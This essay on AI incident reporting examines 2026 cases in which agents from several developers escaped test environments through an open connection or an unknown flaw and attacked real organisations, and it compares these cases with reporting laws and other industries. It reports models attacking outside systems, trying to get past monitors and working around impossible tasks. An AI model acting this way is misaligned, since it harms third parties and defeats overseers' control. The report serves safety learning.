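Under the old policy, reaching a threshold was supposed to lead to stronger safeguards or a pause. The new policy relies more on Anthropic describing its risks accurately, so a mistake in a risk report can do more damage than before.

Applying the threshold for automated AI research depends heavily on the company's own judgement. Under Anthropic's policy, the threshold is met when the company observes or expects a doubling in the rate of progress and AI's contribution to the research is a plausible main cause. In April 2026 Anthropic clarified that doubling its researchers' productivity would not be enough, since twice the effort does not necessarily produce twice the progress. To decide whether it has met the threshold, the company has to estimate how fast progress would have been without much help from AI.

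Suppose a developer's risk report understates how much AI is speeding up its research, and outside reviewers catch the mistake three months later. If progress is twice as fast as before, the models will have improved by then as much as they used to in six months. The developer may also have trained a new model with safeguards chosen for a slower pace.

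## Reports to regulators and lessons between companies

A company can also learn from accidents at other organisations without having one itself. Most organisations make little use of these lessons, because they may not hear about an accident or it may not seem to apply to them.

### Why someone else's accident seems irrelevant

In 2006, Richard Cook and David Woods, who studied how people work in hazardous systems, called the second problem "distancing through differencing". People who hear about an accident elsewhere notice how the place, the equipment and the staff differ from their own, and conclude that it couldn't happen to them. Their example is a fire at an American factory. The company had already had a similar fire at a plant overseas, but the American staff saw little to learn from it because they thought the workers there were less skilled and less careful.

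Both problems appear in the Deepwater Horizon disaster. On 20 April 2010 the drilling rig exploded in the Gulf of Mexico, killing 11 people. Four months earlier, another rig owned by the same company, Transocean, had come close to a similar accident in the British North Sea. Both crews believed a test had shown that their well was sealed, and began replacing the heavy drilling mud in it with seawater, which is lighter and pushes down less on the oil and gas below. In both cases the seal failed, gas entered the well, and the crew missed the early signs, but the North Sea crew shut the well in time.

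In response to its near miss, Transocean prepared slides warning crews not to relax after a successful test, and on 14 April 2010 it sent an advisory to rigs in the North Sea. The presidential commission that investigated the Deepwater Horizon disaster found that neither reached the rig's crew. Transocean argued that the near miss was irrelevant because it happened at a different stage of the work and a different kind of barrier failed. The commission considered these differences largely cosmetic.

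Nobody can know whether the slides would have saved the rig, since its crew already had training in well control and still misread the signs. But the commission's reasoning suggests a useful test, which is whether a difference between two incidents would have prevented the accident. For example, a different type of seal would not have helped a crew that had stopped watching for a leak.

### How a lesson reached Anthropic in two days

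On 21 July 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that its models had caused the intrusion at Hugging Face. Anthropic began searching its own records on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity evaluations the same day. By 24 July it had found three incidents of its own. Anthropic reached two of the affected organisations, and neither had noticed the intrusion. Without the search, these incidents might have stayed unknown for much longer.

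Anthropic says OpenAI's disclosure prompted its search. The disclosure probably proved useful mainly because Anthropic searched broadly, for any sign that a model had reached the internet from an environment that should have been sealed. OpenAI's models had escaped through a previously unknown software flaw, whereas Anthropic's had used an internet connection that someone had left open by mistake. If Anthropic had looked only for models exploiting unknown flaws, it would have missed all three incidents.

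Anthropic had also kept transcripts of its test runs and could use an AI agent to search them, whereas a drilling company can't review every well its crews have closed in the same way. Both AI companies ran the same kind of test, and the disclosure described a condition that another developer could check for. Publicity may also have played a part. Reporters were asking whether other developers had the same problem, which gave Anthropic good reason to find out before an outsider did.

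Even so, once Anthropic had found its incidents, it stressed how they differed from OpenAI's. Its July account lists four differences, two of which soon looked weaker. One was that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a fault in the models, a judgement Anthropic had dropped by September. The other was that its newest model had stopped when it realised its target was real, but it later emerged that this may have been luck. Stressing the differences was less harmful than the distancing Cook and Woods describe, because Anthropic searched first and drew the distinctions afterwards. However, another developer that read only the list could have concluded that all it needed was a well-sealed test environment.

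Anthropic then used OpenAI's incident to test its own models in simulations that copied parts of the attack on Hugging Face. It also asked the outside organisations that test its models to confirm that every exercise can be solved, since agents facing an impossible task often look for a way around it, as OpenAI's agents had done. Anthropic also advised them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", instead of telling the model that it has no access, because if that claim turns out to be false, it can mislead the model about everything it finds afterwards.

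### One supplier and four companies

By disclosing one incident, OpenAI also set off a search that revealed another of its own. On 27 July Anthropic told Irregular, the company that had built its test environments, about the three incidents. Two days later Irregular told OpenAI that OpenAI's models had also reached the internet from Irregular's tests, and OpenAI (2026) published this on 4 August.

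Meta and Google were affected too. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular notified the affected developers in late July and later confirmed that all four companies' breaches were part of the same issue. Google's Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems in May, but Google confirmed its part only in September, about seven weeks after Anthropic's announcement.

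Constantin argues that the four failures, which looked separate to anyone reading the announcements one at a time, were largely one problem at one supplier. On this view, they show more about how developers manage suppliers than about what their models can do. Constantin is right about the open connection. But if developers treat everything that happened as a supplier's mistake, they may not ask why their models attacked real companies. Asking this led Anthropic to find biased reasoning and recklessness in its own models. In a statement quoted in Semafor's *Hacks put pressure on third-party model testers* (2026), Irregular stressed that this was not a "sandbox escape or a sophisticated cyber action".

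A shared supplier can also help lessons spread between companies. Irregular knew which of its customers had used the faulty environment and could warn them directly. Anthropic's January incident occurred in tests built by the same supplier, so an earlier search by any of the four companies might have protected the other three.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) did not benefit from OpenAI's disclosure in the same way. It began a cybersecurity evaluation on 25 July, four days after the disclosure, and gave the agents internet access. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, its security team noticed unusual data transfers on 28 July and found that agents had acted against real people and organisations. OpenAI says AISI contained the activity within about an hour of detecting it.

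AISI had opened its environment on purpose, so a report about models escaping from a sealed one may have seemed to describe a different problem. This is conjecture, and four days is also a short time to rethink a test. But in both cases the danger was that agents would attack systems outside the exercise, and an open connection made this easier. Two of the 19 events AISI identified involved an OpenAI model. In one, the model reused an access token that another developer's agent had left in public, so one company's incident contributed directly to another's.

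### What the laws require

Companies shared most of these lessons voluntarily, although OpenAI had little choice once Hugging Face had announced an attack. Laws in Europe and California now require some reports, and a New York law will from January 2027. The table lists the main duties for developers of the most capable general-purpose models.

| | EU AI Act, Article 55 | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act |
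| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| In force | Yes | Since January 2026 | From January 2027 |
| What counts | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or infringement of fundamental rights | Four kinds of "critical safety incident" | The same four kinds |
| Deadline | "Without undue delay" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours |
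| Who receives the report | The EU's AI Office | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in an emergency | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
| Near misses | No | Only some deception of the developer by a model | As in California |
| Models used only in-house | Apparently not | Yes | Yes |
| What comes back to the industry | No summary required by Article 55 | An annual anonymised summary, starting in 2027 | An annual report |

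The EU also has a voluntary code of practice for these developers, which sets fixed deadlines for reporting "without undue delay". A developer that has signed it must send a first report within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five days of a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days of a death and 15 days of most other serious harm. Sidhu and colleagues describe a similar set of deadlines in Article 73 of the AI Act, which covers high-risk AI systems.

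The definitions of a reportable incident are narrow enough to exclude much of what developers learned in 2026. Three of California's four kinds of incident require injury, death or catastrophic harm. The agents that attacked Hugging Face injured nobody, and nothing suggests that they did a billion dollars of damage. The fourth kind, a model deceiving its developer, counts only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside an evaluation designed to bring it out. OpenAI's evaluation was designed to bring out hacking, so it is debatable whether the exclusion applied.

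The European duty has a different gap. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that the duty applies once a model is on the market, and OpenAI never released the research model that drove most of the attack. About 5% of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so whether OpenAI had to report the intrusion may depend on whether that model was already on sale in Europe, which would be an odd test given how few of the agents used it.

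California's law covers in-house models better. It also requires the largest developers to send the state regular summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. These summaries are confidential, so they may help the state but not other developers. The first public summary of reported incidents isn't due until 2027, and a supplier's fault can spread through the industry much faster than that.

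### Whether duties produce reports

The inspector general's second study of American hospitals is a rare test of how well such duties work. Maxwell reports that the hospitals had captured 94 harm events, and that federal or state rules required them to report 15 of these to an outside body. They reported five of those 15, and voluntarily reported seven of the other 79.

Hospitals reported a third of the events they had to report and 9% of the rest. The duty to report may have helped, but events that carry this duty also tend to be more serious, so hospitals might have reported more of them anyway. Hospitals had to report only 15 events, so the true reporting rate for such events could plausibly be anywhere from about 12% to 62%. Even at 62%, hospitals would be failing to report more than a third of them.

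The one-third figure also leaves out harm that hospitals never captured and so could not have reported. If the rules applied to the same share (16%) of all 266 events that hospitals answered for, then about 42 were reportable, and hospitals reported 12% of those. A company that can't detect its incidents can comply in good faith with a reporting law and still tell the regulator very little.

Some reporting duties seem to change behaviour. Wei and Heim cite a study of laws that made American companies report data breaches to state attorneys general. Complaints of identity theft fell by about 10% on average, possibly because firms became more careful. The study also found that companies in states that exempted encrypted data did not report breaches even when the thieves had also taken the key. In states that closed this loophole, complaints about data breaches fell by 13%.

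The evaluation exemption in California's law could work in a similar way. The exemption is reasonable, but a company decides what an evaluation is designed to elicit, and may decide this after seeing the result. The company could reduce the temptation to do so by recording each evaluation's purpose and permitted targets before running it.

### How many reports would be useful

There is a good case for extending the laws to near misses, because a regulator that hears only about deaths and disasters will have very few cases to learn from. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that near misses are up to 300 times as common as harmful events. They also describe a hospital study in which 82% of reported incidents did no harm.

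A regulator could also receive more reports than it can read. Mills (2026) reports in *Scoop*, citing unnamed sources, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of problematic behaviour by models, including escapes from test environments and attempts to get past monitors. Many were not public, and most were not known to have caused harm outside the companies. Some came from tests meant to provoke bad behaviour, so the figure mixes ordinary test results with near misses and incidents.

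A rare fault produces many incidents when a developer runs enough tests. Anthropic found that its Opus 5.5 model tried to escape in 1.5% of runs of a test it could solve only by escaping. At that rate, 300,000 runs would produce 4,500 attempts. Reporting each one to a regulator separately would be pointless, because they would all have much the same cause.

The number of reports alone doesn't make wider reporting impossible, since NASA's aviation reporting system handled more than 100,000 in 2023. A developer could group episodes by cause, then report one representative case with a count and the number of runs searched. Sidhu and colleagues list the counting of repeated failures as an open problem. Without an agreed method, one developer could report a single incident while another reports 4,500 for the same fault.

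### What lawsuits do to the record

A company may also avoid writing down what it knows. McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, gives this as the main reason companies don't share incidents. To win damages, a person suing a company has to establish that a harm occurred. An honest incident report can help do that, and courts can order the company to hand it over. In March 2026 a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction, and about 2,000 similar lawsuits were waiting on the outcome.

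According to McGregor, many companies instead collect complaints and bug reports, which serve some of the same purposes without using the words "harm" or "incident". McGregor advises companies to collect incidents internally and have their lawyers turn them into engineering requirements that don't add to the company's liability. This would get some faults fixed, but it could remove the explanation of how they came about. An engineer who receives the requirement "agents must not read configuration files" won't learn that somebody approved running agents next to customer data, so the company is likely to correct the error without questioning the decision behind it.

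Legal exposure is more likely to leave gaps in staff's written judgements than in automatic logs. Software records an agent's commands automatically, and a company that deletes evidence may get into worse trouble than one that keeps it. The Next Web reports that 15 American states had told OpenAI to preserve its documents on the Hugging Face breach. But a duty officer who thinks a plaintiff's lawyer may read the ticket has a reason not to write "we saw this in May and carried on", even though an investigator would learn more from that sentence than from more logs.

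McGregor draws on long experience of collecting incidents but doesn't measure how much companies leave out. Hospital evidence suggests that lawsuits are only part of the problem. Since 2005 a federal law has let American hospitals keep certain safety analyses out of court, yet they still miss about half of the harm they cause. OpenAI and Anthropic also published long accounts of their failures in 2026, when they faced a real prospect of lawsuits and official inquiries. Legal protection for incident analyses would probably help somewhat, as long as it didn't hide the underlying facts from people who had been harmed.

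Trade secrets also restrict sharing. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI have sought significant control over what outside evaluators can publish. Some details of an attack need to stay private until the victims have repaired their systems. But another developer usually needs to know only what condition to search for, and a company can often describe that condition without revealing how it trains its models.

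### What a database of news reports can teach

Outsiders have tried to build a shared record of AI incidents without the companies' help. McGregor began work on the AI Incident Database in 2018, and it opened to the public in 2020. Anyone can submit news reports of harm, or near harm, allegedly involving an AI system. Editors review the submissions and group reports of the same event. Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, counted 2,813 reports about 547 incidents by September 2023.

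The database helps people find out what has already gone wrong elsewhere. A company about to launch a chatbot for people with eating disorders could find the case of Tessa, a chatbot that an American charity withdrew in 2023 after it reportedly gave harmful advice. The company could then test its own chatbot for the same failure. The database also gives researchers and regulators examples from outside companies' own publicity.

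The database is a poor guide to how often things go wrong. Journalists write about what is new, visible or shocking, so a rise in entries could mean more harm, more coverage or more volunteers. The database also doesn't record how many times each system worked properly. A single entry can cover one event or hundreds. Dixon and Frase's examples from 2023 include an investigation into Tesla's driver-assistance system that covered more than 736 crashes, and a single faked photograph of an explosion.

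News reports also contain little about causes, because reporters seldom see logs, training records or the minutes of the meeting where someone accepted the risk. The OECD's incident monitor, which gathers news stories automatically, has an entry on the Irregular tests titled *AI Security Testing Failures Lead to Unauthorized System Access* (2026). Its AI-written summary names three developers and gives a misconfigured test environment as the cause. That was reasonable in August, but by late September Google had joined the list and Anthropic had concluded that its models' biased reasoning was also a cause. An entry that keeps the first explanation can spread it widely after the company has revised it.

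Near misses inside a company rarely reach the news. Anthropic's search of its transcripts and OpenAI's June alert could not have entered such a database until the companies published them.

### Designing something better

Wei and Heim reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries and identified seven choices that any such system involves. The table applies them to California's law and the AI Incident Database.

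| Choice | California's SB 53 | AI Incident Database |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Policy goal | Mainly accountability | Learning |
| Who reports to whom | Developers to the state | The public to a non-profit |
| Type of incident | Safety and security | Any alleged harm involving AI |
| How far the risk has developed | Mostly actual harm | Harm and near harm |
| Enforcement | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| Anonymity | The state knows the company, but its summary is anonymised | Entries usually rest on published news |
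| What happens after a report | State review and an annual summary | Publication |

Wei and Heim found that few systems serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals need different designs. A company will hesitate to volunteer its near misses to an agency that can punish it. The laws provide some accountability and the database provides some learning, but neither gives developers a private place to report near misses to people who understand the technology and have no power over them.

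Copying aviation's incident reporting programme might not be enough to create a working one for AI. American railways tried a similar programme, also run by NASA, but Wei and Heim report that only 23 of about 800 companies took part. AI has the advantage that a few developers build most of the leading models, so a handful of agreements would cover them. But these developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share the technical details that others would need to learn from a report. Dixon and Frase propose combining compulsory, voluntary and public reporting, and adding an independent agency to investigate the worst incidents.

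Developers' published policies contain little about learning from one another. Sidhu and colleagues examined the safety frameworks of 11 companies in a paper for a July 2026 workshop. Eight clearly offered rewards to outsiders who find security flaws. Six had a clear channel for reporting problems, and five clearly described how they respond to incidents. Only Microsoft and NVIDIA had a clear way of tracing harm caused further down the supply chain, for instance by watermarking model outputs.

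The survey covers only what companies publish, so a company may have practices in-house that the survey lists as missing. It found that OpenAI had published a plan for responding to incidents but no operational details, and OpenAI has since published many. None of the practices it compared involves warning other developers or checking one's own records after another developer's accident, so it can't show how many companies do either.

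A company could adopt such a check without waiting for a law or a database. Whenever another developer or supplier publicly reports a serious incident, a named person would describe the dangerous condition in general terms, search the company's own records for it within two weeks, and write down what the search covered and found. Anthropic's first search missed a fourth incident, so the written account should list any transcripts that nobody searched.
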